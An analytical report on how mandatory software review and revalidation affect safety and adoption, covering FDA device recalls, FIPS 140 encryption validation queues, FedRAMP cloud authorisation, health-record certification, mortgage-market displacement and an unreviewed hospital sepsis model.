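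### Recalls caused by later changes

The classic figures on the danger of changing approved software come from medical devices. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 (7.7%) to software failures. Of those 242, 192 (79%) came from defects that makers introduced when they changed the software after its first production and distribution.

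The 79% is the share of software recalls caused by changes made after first sale, though people often quote it as if a change were four times as dangerous as a new product. A device may have one first version and 30 updates over ten years, and if each version were equally likely to cause a recall, 97% of software recalls would come from the updates. The FDA did not report how many changes manufacturers made in those years, so nobody can calculate the risk of a single change from these figures. They do show that a check before first sale, however thorough, would have missed most of the software faults that led to recalls, because those faults did not yet exist.

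The FDA concluded that a maker should analyse how a change could affect the rest of the program and retest the parts that had been working (regression testing). A two-line change can break a function elsewhere in the program that relied on the old behaviour.

The evidence is old, and makers now use far better testing tools. But the rules for revalidating devices are still looser than those for first approval. Makers of the riskiest devices can change them through supplements to the original premarket approval, and the FDA rarely asks for new clinical data with those supplements. Some modified heart defibrillators approved this way had wires that later fractured or lost their insulation, and patients died or did not get the shock they needed.

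### Testing encryption modules

It is easier to see how long revalidation takes for encryption than for devices, because the US government publishes its queue of encryption products awaiting review. Federal agencies may protect sensitive data only with encryption modules (the software or hardware that does the encrypting) that have passed a standard called FIPS 140. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the scheme with Canada's cybersecurity agency. A vendor first pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module. The laboratory sends its report to the programme, where the module waits for a reviewer, goes through rounds of questions and then receives a certificate for that specific version.

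Early in the programme, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in 80 (49%) of the 164 modules they tested and documentation errors in 158 (96%). Of 332 tests of individual encryption algorithms, 88 (27%) found security flaws. These figures are lower bounds on q, the share of candidates with faults in the break-even rule, because review may have missed some faults. They are from the programme's first years, and experienced vendors have probably learned to fix common faults before submitting.

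Validation has missed some faults. In 2013 the OpenSSL project, whose software encrypts much of the web's traffic, disclosed that a coding error prevented one of the random number generators in its module from running at all, although laboratories had tested the module and NIST had certified it. In 2017 researchers found that security chips from Infineon, some with FIPS certificates, had for years generated keys that attackers could break. Testers had checked that the chips followed the standard, but the weakness came from a shortcut the chips used to choose prime numbers.

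### The queue in 2026

The wait for validation of cryptographic modules was notoriously long for years. NIST began accepting modules under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, but only 19 had completed validation by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then offered provisional certificates for modules submitted before January 2024. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for a testing laboratory, estimated that the programme had about 15 staff and that the provisional certificates had not shortened waits much. The programme issued seven validations in August and September 2025. It planned to clear the queue by mid-2026, partly by reviewing some simpler software modules less fully.

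An Amazon module that appeared on the Modules in Process (MIP) list in May 2025 waited 329 days for a review to start, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from an archive of certification records. Review and questions then took 48 days. Waiting, which does nothing to find defects, made up 87% of the total time.

The list grew from 236 modules in September 2025 to 295 on 28 June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), and then shrank quickly. Later sec-certs copies show 244 modules on 24 July and 217 on 10 August. At least 51 modules must have left the list in the 26 days to 24 July, although vendors may have withdrawn some of them. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 24 November had 182 entries, of which it displayed 174.

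| Stage on 24 November 2026 | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for review to start | 12 |
| Fee payment | 2 |
| In review | 72 |
| Questions with the laboratory | 50 |
| Questions with the government reviewers | 20 |
| Waiting for a corrected submission | 15 |
| Final steps | 3 |

Eight of the 12 modules waiting for review had waited less than a month. The other four, all from the memory chip maker SK hynix, had waited between 11 and 15 months, which suggests a problem particular to that company. No module had been in its current round of review for more than four months. Laboratories or vendors held up 65 of the 174 modules, so hiring more government reviewers would not speed those up.

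Published estimates are out of date. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the wait before review at close to two years, which is longer than the typical module now waits. Its estimate for the whole process, including preparation and laboratory testing, is 18 to 30 months and $200,000 or more, which may still be roughly right after subtracting whatever the queue used to add. Faster reviews may also miss more problems, because reviewers look at less. Comparing the vulnerabilities that researchers later find in modules from the lighter and fuller reviews would help to show whether they do.

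### A validated old version or a patched new one

A FIPS certificate covers one version of a module. If a vendor fixes a security flaw, the fixed version has no certificate until the programme has checked it. Until then, a customer bound by the rules must choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version without a certificate.

Waiting for review can quickly become riskier than installing a patch immediately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have a 1% chance each month of exploiting the known flaw, and the patch has a 2% chance of introducing an equally serious fault, which review would catch half the time. Waiting for review avoids a 1% risk but adds 1% for each month it lasts, so waiting more than a month leaves the customer less safe. A wait like the Amazon module's 377 days would add about 12%. If nobody yet knows how to exploit the flaw, the monthly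 risk may be 0.05%, and waiting a year would be safer.

Vendors face the same rules and sometimes leave faults unrepaired. OpenSSL decided not to fix its broken random number generator, saying that changing a validated module took considerable expense and effort. The decision did no harm because the generator did not run, so nobody could have been using it, and experts already distrusted the algorithm. The same policy would have been dangerous if the fault had been in a working part.

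Vendors can avoid much revalidation by keeping the validated module small. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL in 2014, the faulty code lay outside the validated module, so agencies could install the fix at once without affecting the module's certificate. NIST also has a shorter route, with limited retesting, for new versions that fix a publicly listed vulnerability. FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for federal use, went further in January 2025 with a policy that allows providers to run patched versions of validated modules.

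### The switch to post-quantum encryption

A large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so NIST published replacement algorithms in August 2024. NIST wants the switch made quickly, but validation slows it down. The case for testing is stronger here because vendors have to write new code, which has more faults. But delay is also unusually harmful, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, so each month of waiting permanently exposes another month of traffic.

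*CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that SafeLogic, a vendor, had submitted a module with post-quantum algorithms on 19 May 2026. On 24 November, 189 days later, the module was still on NIST's list, in the question stage. That wait was for the government's part of the process and came on top of laboratory work. Two post-quantum libraries from another company, Code Siren, had been waiting since July, one for a corrected submission and the other for its laboratory to answer questions.

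Since the older standard's deadline in late September 2026, new federal purchases have needed FIPS 140-3 certificates, though existing systems may keep modules with older certificates, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a vendor's guide. An agency can therefore keep running an old module without post-quantum protection but cannot buy a new product that offers it until that product is certified. Private companies outside federal supply chains can switch earlier, so the review delays adoption most for the government's own systems.

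Hybrid encryption shortens that delay. A connection can derive its key from both an old approved algorithm and a new one, so an attacker has to break both. NIST already allows such combinations as long as one part is approved. A flaw in the new code usually leaves the connection about as safe as before, and an organisation can start protecting traffic while the new module is under review. This lowers L, the loss from a defect, without requiring a faster review.

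### Approving the change plan in advance

Regulators can also review a type of change once and then let firms make it repeatedly. Makers of AI medical devices have a strong reason to want this, since they may retrain their software every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software.

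The plan has three parts: a list of the specific modifications the maker intends to make, the methods for developing and testing each one, including what counts as a pass, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a program that finds strokes on brain scans might let the maker retrain it on scans from new hospitals, provided it still detects at least 92% of strokes on a test set the developers have never used. The maker could then release each retrained version without a new submission. It could not use the plan to add a different disease, and it would have to discard any version that failed the test or ask the FDA to review it.

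Covered changes do not have to wait for FDA review, but makers must still test them. Reviewers must judge the test before they see the versions it will screen, which is a weakness. A maker that tries many retrained versions against the same test set will eventually pass one by luck, like the bank developers who try 20 versions of a model. Using fresh test data for each release reduces that risk but costs money. A test set can also become outdated if hospitals buy new scanners, so a version could pass the agreed test and still do badly on current patients. Many AI device recalls came in the first year after clearance, so a plan is safest when the maker has to monitor results after each release.

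Software teams have long used the same idea, which they call standard changes. Puppet found firms that approve a type of change in advance once the delivery team has shown it can make that change safely. Replacing an expiring security certificate is a typical candidate, because staff have done it hundreds of times and can reverse it in minutes.

The FDA applies a related principle to the software that makers use in their factories and quality systems. Its guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, finalised in September 2025, does not cover software inside devices. A maker first defines what the software is for, then asks whether a failure could foreseeably compromise patients' safety. For software that controls the temperature of a sterilising machine, the maker should write detailed test scripts and keep the results, because a failure could put patients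 at risk. Staff can informally test software that records employees' completed training and write a short note of what they found, since a failure there generally would not endanger patients. The maker can also rely on the vendor's own testing.

Before this guidance, many manufacturers ran full scripted tests on everything, partly because they feared inspectors' objections, much as some banks validated tools that barely counted as models. A company that spends 300 hours documenting tests of its training records has less time to test its steriliser. Whether manufacturers change their practices will depend on how inspectors treat the first companies that submit only a short note.

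## When review speeds adoption

Defenders of mandatory review argue that it can speed adoption, a benefit missed by counting only the months of waiting. Buyers who cannot judge a product may refuse it or wait for others to try it first, and they may buy sooner once someone credible has checked it. A review that holds a product back for six months could therefore bring it into wide use earlier than no review would, making the adoption delay negative.

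### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital gains $100,000 from a good diagnostic program and loses $300,000 from a bad one, and that 70% of the programs on sale are good. The average purchase loses $20,000, so the hospital buys none of them, including the good ones. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market failure in 1970, with used cars as the example. If reviewers keep half of the bad programs off the market, 82% of the rest are good, the average purchase gains about $29,000, and the hospital buys.

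Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010) argued in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* that approval can increase use even if it does little to raise average quality, because it forces firms to produce information they otherwise would not. Their 2009 draft, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, sets out the model.

Nobody in the model knows a product's true quality, but the firm has a better estimate than the regulator. The firm can pay for up to two tests, whose results are public, and then submit the product or drop it. It would profit from selling a product of modest quality, but the regulator's standard is higher. Suppose the firm has seen 4 successes in 10 trials, for an estimated quality of 0.40, and the regulator requires 0.41. Without a regulator, the firm would start selling at once. With one, it has to run a test, and a success raises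 the estimate to 5 in 11, or 0.45. A firm with a weaker record of 3 in 10 needs two successes to qualify. Testing also reduces uncertainty. If the first firm runs two tests and one succeeds, the standard deviation of its estimate falls from 0.148 to 0.137.

Carpenter and colleagues consider buyers who try one product at a time, learn from using it, and face a penalty if they abandon it. They conclude that these buyers move from a poor product to a better one sooner, and respond more to price, when regulation has reduced their uncertainty. They claim that this holds even for buyers who do not mind risk.

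That last claim is doubtful. In standard theory, a buyer who is indifferent to risk should be more willing to try an uncertain product than a familiar one with the same expected quality, since he can keep it if it turns out well and drop it if it does not. A penalty for dropping products weakens this incentive but does not obviously reverse the preference. The argument is easier to defend for buyers who dislike risk, such as a hospital manager who would be blamed for a bad purchase.

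The model also assumes that test results reach every buyer, and it leaves out fraud and most of the costs of regulation. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the model alone cannot justify creating a new regulator. The evidence they cite is thin. The economist Marc Law found in 2003 that Americans consumed more of the foods their states regulated, but most of those laws did not require approval before sale.

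### Certified health records

Electronic health records look like a good test because the US government began certifying them just as hospitals started buying them in large numbers. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, hospitals could receive extra Medicare and Medicaid payments if they used a certified system in ways the government defined as "meaningful use". The Congressional Budget Office expected the payments to cost about $30 billion.

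A 2017 difference-in-differences study in *Health Affairs*, led by Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan, compared short-term acute care hospitals, which were eligible for the payments, with hospitals that were not. Rehabilitation, psychiatric and long-term care hospitals were ineligible, according to the American Hospital Association (2016). The table gives the average yearly rise, in percentage points, in the share of hospitals with electronic records, taken from a Healthcare Innovation news report on the study.

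| Hospitals | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Not eligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

The two changes differ by about 7.9 points a year, or roughly 40 points over five years. Adler-Milstein attributed this gain to the law, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. However, eligible hospitals were already adopting records faster than the other group before the payments began, and new technologies often spread slowly at first and then accelerate. Some of the 7.9 points might therefore have come without the law, though the effect is too large for these trends to explain all of it.

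It is hard to tell how much of the faster adoption came from certification, because the payments and the certificates arrived together. Hospitals ineligible for the payments could also buy certified systems, and their annual adoption rate rose by only 3.2 percentage points. If certification reassured eligible and ineligible hospitals equally, its effect was probably no larger than that, since the 3.2 points also include other changes after 2010, such as better software. This limit is rough, because a certificate designed around general hospitals may have been less reassuring to ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals.

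A private commission had certified hospital record systems since 2007, but before the payments began, adoption among eligible hospitals rose by only about 3 percentage points a year. For-profit hospitals responded especially strongly to the law, as one would expect if money mattered most. According to *Early results from the hospital electronic health record incentive programs*, the government also let some hospitals with many Medicaid patients collect a payment before they met the criteria, because it feared that they could not raise the capital for a system. This evidence suggests that cost was the main obstacle and doubts about quality a minor one.

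Vendors could also cheat on certification. The Justice Department alleged that eClinicalWorks, a large vendor, had to show that its software could retrieve any drug code from a standard database, but programmed in only the 16 codes needed for the test. The company settled in 2017 for $155 million. Doctors who relied on the certificate bought the software with more confidence than was warranted.

### One security review for many agencies

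Review can also save time when agencies reuse its results, as in FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Since 2011, a provider has been able to go through one security review that every federal agency can rely on. In the traditional process, the provider hires a private assessor to test the service, an agency sponsors the service and reviews its security file, and the FedRAMP office checks the result. Other agencies can then use the same file when they authorise the service for themselves.

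Whether a shared review speeds adoption depends on how long it takes and how many agencies use it. In a hypothetical case, five agencies want the same service, and the provider can handle only one review at a time. If each agency did its own six-month review, they would get the service after 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 months. If a shared review takes 12 months and each agency then needs one more month, all five get the service after 13 months. The first agency waits seven months longer, but the average wait falls from 18 months to 13. If the shared review takes 24 months, only the fifth agency gets the service sooner.

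By April 2023, 24 major federal agencies held 1,478 authorisations for about 300 cloud services, or about five per service, according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The number of authorisations had grown by 60% since July 2019. Eight providers told GAO that they had spent $12.4 million in total on getting authorised, or about $1.5 million each. A provider with five agency customers can spread that amount over them at about $300,000 each, while a provider with only one has to recover the full amount from it.

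The growth in reuse is weak evidence that review speeds adoption, because agencies have to use FedRAMP, cloud computing was growing everywhere, and GAO had no comparison group. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) also found that the process kept some services out. Officials at 15 of the 24 agencies reported difficulty obtaining authorised services. Officials at 11 of those said they had been unable to buy some services, or had faced long delays, because the vendor could not or would not go through the process. The housing department had to restart a purchase when its vendor gave up its authorisation as too expensive to maintain. Authorised services make up less than 1% of those sold commercially, though many of the rest would be of no use to a government agency.

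### The FedRAMP reform

Before the reform, FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years and had a backlog of more than 75 (FedRAMP, 2025). In July 2024 the White House budget office ordered an overhaul. The average authorisation time fell from over a year to about five weeks by August 2025, according to the General Services Administration, which runs the programme (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP completed 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025, against fewer than 50 a year before.

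Users saved less time than these large improvements suggest. The "final review time" of under 30 days in FedRAMP (2025) excludes the provider's preparation and the private assessor's tests. The 144 also include much of the backlog, and each service in that backlog had already been authorised by at least one agency for its own use. Faster final review changed little for those agencies and mainly helped the ones waiting to reuse the file.

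A second part of the reform, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the written documentation with measurements of a service's security and aims to automate at least 80% of the checks. The first certificate outside the pilot phase came 17 months after officials announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025 (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). The search company Perplexity got the first full certificate at the middle level of security around the start of November 2026, and nearly 100 other products had entered the process. Providers can now get the entry-level certificate without an agency sponsor, then pay for a more demanding review as agencies show interest (FedRAMP, 2026). This addresses the housing department's problem, since vendors are less likely to give up if they spend heavily only after finding customers.

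The number of certified services has grown to about 660, judging by a July 2026 test in which FedRAMP contacted them all. That is nearly double the 2024 total, but it counts the services available to agencies, not how much agencies use them. FedRAMP officials have said publicly that agencies already use the pilot products widely, but conceded that they lack the data to show it. Without that data, nobody can tell whether the reform has sped up adoption or only certification.

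### A seal without the information

FedRAMP's approval of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, shows how approval can increase use without reducing uncertainty. In late 2024 the programme's reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" because Microsoft had never fully explained how it protects data moving between servers (Dudley and Burke, 2026, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*). FedRAMP authorised the service anyway, with a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies, and the ruling helped Microsoft expand a government business worth billions of dollars (passage quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security*).

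In the model by Carpenter and colleagues, approval helps buyers because the regulator can refuse it, which forces the firm to run tests. In this case, Microsoft did not supply the information and still got approval. ProPublica reported that the company wore the reviewers down over five years and that the programme lacked resources. Private assessors had also vetted the service, but providers hire and pay their own assessors. After such an approval, buyers adopt a service faster but are no better informed, and a study that counted only users would record this as a success.

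### Authorisation as a condition of payment

Review can also speed adoption by helping products qualify for payment. Medicare generally pays for a device only if the FDA has authorised it. The American Medical Association, which maintains the billing codes that US doctors use, requires FDA authorisation for a permanent code if the product cannot legally be sold without it.

In April 2018, the FDA authorised the first AI program that could screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Its billing code took effect in January 2021, and Medicare did not set a national price until 2022. Routine payment required FDA authorisation but came nearly four years after it, a gap like the one Sexton and colleagues measured for other novel devices.

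Insurance claims give some idea of how use developed. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Wu, Zou and colleagues searched 11 billion US claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes created for medical AI. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two kinds, those that assess coronary artery disease and those that screen for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. Authorisation alone evidently did not lead to many paid uses.

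The insurance claims cannot show how much payment increased use, because a program had no claims until it had its own billing code. Doctors may have used the eye-screening program before 2021 and billed it under another code or not at all. Many radiology programs never get a separate code, since hospitals cover them from the ordinary fee for a scan. A better comparison would use the makers' own usage records and track clinics whose patients' insurers began paying on different dates.

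### Clear rules and unclear ones

Firms can also adopt a technology sooner when they know what review will require, even if an uncertain requirement would cost the same on average. Suppose a new credit model is worth $3 million to a bank, and satisfying its examiners costs $2 million, so the bank gains $1 million by going ahead. Now suppose the cost is equally likely to be $0.5 million or $3.5 million, and the bank won't know which until the rule is clarified. Going ahead immediately still gains $1 million on average. But if the bank waits for the rule to be clarified, it gains $2.5 million half the time and drops the project the other half, for an average gain of $1.25 million. Unless the delay costs more than $0.25 million, the bank will wait.

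The best measurement of this effect is Stern's finding that device reviews became much faster after the FDA published its criteria. For banks, the only evidence is opinion. GAO interviewed regulators, trade groups, banks and technology firms for *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and some industry representatives said that uncertainty over how rules might apply made firms cautious about AI. GAO warned that the interviews cannot be generalised. Most of the regulators thought their existing legal powers were generally sufficient to supervise firms' use of AI, and several industry groups and financial institutions broadly agreed. A large bank said false but convincing output was a key reason banks keep generative AI out of lending decisions, and a clearer rule would not fix that problem.

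Enforcement was rare. The OCC, which supervises every national bank, told GAO that it had issued 17 formal findings related to AI since fiscal 2020. If banks held back for fear of examiners, they were reacting mostly to what examiners might do.

Banks have both regulatory and technical reasons to adopt machine learning slowly in lending. They have used it to detect fraud for decades but have been slower to use it to decide who gets a loan, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), a report by the non-profit research group FinRegLab that draws on discussions among large banks. FinRegLab adds that regulators' staff vary widely in their familiarity with these models, which makes adoption more uncertain. Model-risk guidance covers fraud models too, so it cannot be the only reason for the difference. Lenders must also give rejected applicants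 specific reasons, and these are harder to extract from a complex model.

The evidence from hospitals is similar. In a late-2024 survey of 43 US health systems (Poon et al., 2025), 77% named immature tools as a barrier to AI, 47% named financial concerns and 40% named regulatory uncertainty. The concern about immature tools partly supports the confidence argument, since a credible check could show which tools are mature. But all 43 systems were already adopting or testing software that drafts notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient, and this software generally reaches hospitals without FDA review. Doctors can check the drafts themselves, so they have less need for an outside check.

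Officials at 17 of the 24 agencies in GAO's 2026 report also said that conflicting federal guidance on software had caused confusion. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had to clarify in July 2026 that cloud vendors do not need an existing FedRAMP certificate to win a contract. Vendors that thought they needed one may have chosen not to bid.

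Less strict guidance is not necessarily clearer. When US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with lighter guidance in April 2026, bankers complained of confusion. A bank that knew exactly what the old guidance required could have adopted new technology faster under it than under a looser text that examiners had yet to interpret.

### Whether anyone has measured confidence

No published study appears to isolate the effect of confidence on adoption. Grennan and Town came closest, finding that European hospitals' use of stents rose during the American trials. The FDA had required companies to produce information, and buyers acted on it, much as Carpenter and colleagues predicted. But the European stents were already certified, so the rise reflects what doctors learned from the trials rather than trust in an approval.

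The evidence that review delays adoption is much stronger than the evidence that it speeds adoption. The evidence for delay rests on recorded dates, such as when the same stents went on sale in Europe and in the United States. The evidence for faster adoption consists of interviews, FedRAMP totals without a comparison group, and one good study of health records that cannot separate the effect of certification from that of subsidy.

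Rogers's results suggest that review does not add much to buyers' confidence in familiar products. When the FDA stopped reviewing new versions of products such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, more new firms filed patents. They would have had little reason to enter if buyers had lost trust in unreviewed products. Confidence probably matters more for products like stents, where quality varies and doctors cannot judge it for years.

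Carpenter and colleagues proposed a more direct test in a 2009 draft. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the FDA removed safe drugs from sale because their makers had not proved that they worked. If doctors then prescribed the remaining drugs more readily, the reason would probably be greater confidence, since the drugs themselves had not changed. This was still a hypothesis in the draft.

A researcher could also use the FedRAMP backlog to test whether review speeds adoption. More than 75 services were waiting for a final review, and the date each one got through depended partly on its place in the queue. The researcher could compare each service's sales before and after that date with sales of services still waiting. The study would do better to look at sales to private companies, because the certificate gives federal agencies permission to buy as well as reassurance. Private companies do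 not need that permission, so if they bought more after certification, the most likely reason would be that they trusted the review.

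## Activity that moves out of the reach of review

Validation rules cover only certain firms and products. If review makes them slower or more expensive, customers can switch to a supplier that isn't reviewed, and companies can launch in other markets first. Many device makers now say they launch elsewhere before the European Union. The reviewed firms may then become safer while the whole market improves much less, or not at all.

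In a hypothetical market, 4% of products fail without review and 2% fail with it, while 5% fail at suppliers outside the regime. If 30% of customers move to those suppliers, the market's failure rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5%, or 2.9%. Review then lowers the failure rate by 1.1 points, whereas a study of only the reviewed firms would find a 2-point reduction. If two-thirds of customers move, review no longer lowers the market's failure rate.

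Displacement can also make the delay look worse than it is. If banks adopt a better credit model a year late but a lender outside the regime uses it at once, some borrowers do not wait. Displacement can distort difference-in-differences studies too. If banks lose 10 loans to non-banks, a researcher who uses the non-banks as the comparison group will estimate an effect of 20 loans, because bank loans fall by 10 and non-bank loans rise by 10, even though the total has not changed.

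### US mortgages

The best evidence of displacement comes from American mortgages. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (2018), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues studied lenders that take no deposits and so escape most bank regulation. These non-banks made roughly 30% of new mortgages in 2007 and 50% in 2015. Their share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which mainly serves borrowers with weaker credit, reached 75%.

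The researchers looked at four burdens that fell mainly on banks after the financial crisis. Some banks were more exposed than others, so the researchers could compare counties where local banks were heavily affected with those where they were not. The table shows how much more the non-bank share rose between 2008 and 2015 in counties whose exposure was one standard deviation higher.

| Burden on banks | Extra rise in non-bank share (percentage points) |
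|---|---|
| Higher capital requirements | 3.4 |
| Lawsuits over mortgages | 2.0 |
| Stricter capital treatment of the right to service mortgages | 1.9 |
| Closure of a lenient supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision | 1.2 |

Two of the burdens have clear dates, and the non-bank share jumped in both years. The supervisor closed in 2011, and regulators finalised the servicing rule in 2013. Banks cut back where the pressure was greatest, and non-banks filled part of the gap.

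Buchak and colleagues built a model in which banks and non-banks compete on interest rates and service, and used it to divide the national rise among its causes. They attributed about 60% of the 20-percentage-point rise to regulation and about 30% to online lending technology. In their first draft, the shares were 55% and 35%.

The share attributed to regulation is less certain than the county results. The model estimates the regulatory burden from the part of banks' lost business that their rates and service do not explain. If banks also retreated because the crisis had made them less willing to issue mortgages, that effect is wrongly included in the estimate.

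These figures measure the effect of bank regulation as a whole, not of model validation alone. SR 11-7 dates from 2011, so any effect it had on mortgage lending is included in the 60%, but none of the four tests isolates it. The closest test uses the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which moved lenders to tougher examiners who may have looked harder at their models, along with everything else. The shift in market share was smallest in that test.

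A closer legal parallel to SR 11-7 is the guidance that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued in 2013 on loans to companies already deep in debt. Seru (2019) reports in *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* that the guidance kept banks such as JPMorgan and Bank of America out of the riskiest deals, and that non-banks stepped in. By 2017, four firms including KKR and Jefferies had a combined share of more than 10% of a market that had grown by over 40% in four years. Low interest rates also contributed to that growth, so the guidance explains only part of the shift. Seru, who also worked on the mortgage study, concludes that regulators should judge a rule by its effect on banks and non-banks together.

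In *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (2018), Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that non-banks replaced banks only in some parts of the mortgage market. Non-banks have no deposits to fund loans, so they mostly make loans that they can sell. Mandatory validation is therefore less likely to push business out of regulated firms when firms not subject to it cannot supply the same product.

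The displaced mortgages did not perform much worse. Buchak and colleagues found that non-bank borrowers were about 0.02 percentage points more likely to fall at least 60 days behind within two years, a difference equivalent to about three points on a credit score. But this was a mild test, because the comparison covers only loans made between 2010 and 2013, as the housing market was recovering, and sold to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. These government-sponsored buyers set their own lending standards, which loans made outside the banks still had to meet.

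### Faster lenders

Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*, studied lenders that handle the whole application online. These lenders' market share rose from 2% in 2010 to 8% in 2016. They processed a mortgage about 10 days faster than other lenders, a reduction of about 20% of the average time. When applications across the market doubled, processing took 13.5 days longer at traditional lenders and 7.5 days longer at the online ones.

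The online lenders were also faster than other non-banks, which face similarly light regulation. Most of their speed therefore came from technology rather than from avoiding bank rules.

Fuster and colleagues found that default rates on FHA loans were about 25% lower at the faster online lenders, after adjusting for credit scores, loan size and other recorded traits. They suggest that software which checks bank accounts and tax records directly may catch errors and fraud that staff miss. Borrowers who choose to apply online may also be more reliable in ways that are not recorded in the data. Either way, there is no sign in these loans that lenders outside bank supervision were using worse technology.

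Fuster and colleagues also report that two non-bank lenders already offered fully online approval in 2010, while none of the large deposit-taking banks they examined did so until 2017. They attribute the gap to the banks' dependence on branches and loan officers. Nobody appears to have tested whether model validation also contributed.

### Banks and financial technology firms

Newer evidence on this gap covers AI. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 203 financial technology firms and 149 traditional institutions between October 2025 and January 2026. Firms rated their own progress, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to answer.

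| Share of firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI adoption overall | 47% | 30% |
| Classical machine learning, at least piloted | 76% | 73% |
| Generative AI, at least piloted | 69% | 75% |
| Agentic AI, at least piloted | 57% | 45% |
| AI customer support, at least piloted | 82% | 67% |

The adoption gap between fintechs and traditional institutions is only three points for classical machine learning, which includes the credit and fraud models that validators have always checked. If model validation were the main cause of the gap, it should be widest there. Fintechs lead by far more in customer support, which model-risk rules mostly do not cover, and traditional institutions are ahead in generative AI. But these figures count pilots as adoption, and review may matter most between a pilot and full use, where the overall gap is large.

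When asked what held AI back, 23% of firms named the regulatory and legal environment, which ranked sixth behind talent (41%), data (40%), money, technology and the difficulty of measuring results. This is also evidence against regulation as the main explanation, although 69% of firms wanted clearer guidance.

Firm size does not explain the fintechs' lead either. About 43% of firms with more than 50 employees reported advanced adoption, compared with 34% of smaller ones, and fintechs tend to be smaller. Their lead would probably be larger among firms of equal size.

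The likelier explanation is the old systems that come with a firm's age. Data problems affected 49% of traditional institutions and 34% of fintechs, and 39% of traditional institutions still ran AI on their own computers or a local cloud, compared with 23% of fintechs. This evidence is indirect because the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance did not compare firms by age. It also did not separate supervised firms from unsupervised ones. Many fintechs hold financial licences, and most of the traditional institutions are outside the United States and were never subject to SR 11-7.

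The same AI lending tool can face closer scrutiny when a bank buys it than when a credit union does. GAO found that the US regulator of credit unions, unlike the bank regulators, cannot examine the technology companies that serve them, and that its guidance on models lacks detail. GAO suggested in 2015 that Congress consider granting the power to examine these companies, but Congress had not granted it by February 2025.

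### A sepsis alert that nobody had to approve

In medicine, a product can avoid review because of how the law classifies it. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, do better if doctors treat them early. Epic, a large maker of hospital record systems, added a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which the FDA had not reviewed. A 2016 law had exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, provided that a doctor can independently check the basis of its advice, but the limits of the exemption were unclear for years.

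*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in 2,552 of which sepsis developed. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%.

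Doctors had already spotted many of the patients that the model caught. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. That is about one useful warning for every 38 alerts. Wong and colleagues also calculated the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. This was 63% in the Michigan test, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing.

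Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that the researchers had not done so. The researchers had also defined sepsis differently from Epic and tested the model in one health system. But a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, and the figure fell to 47%, no better than chance. The model seems to have relied partly on what doctors were already doing.

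Some hospitals may still have benefited from the alerts, because an alert can be a useful prompt even if it predicts poorly. In a randomised trial of about 600 patients in one emergency department, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that patients whose doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner.

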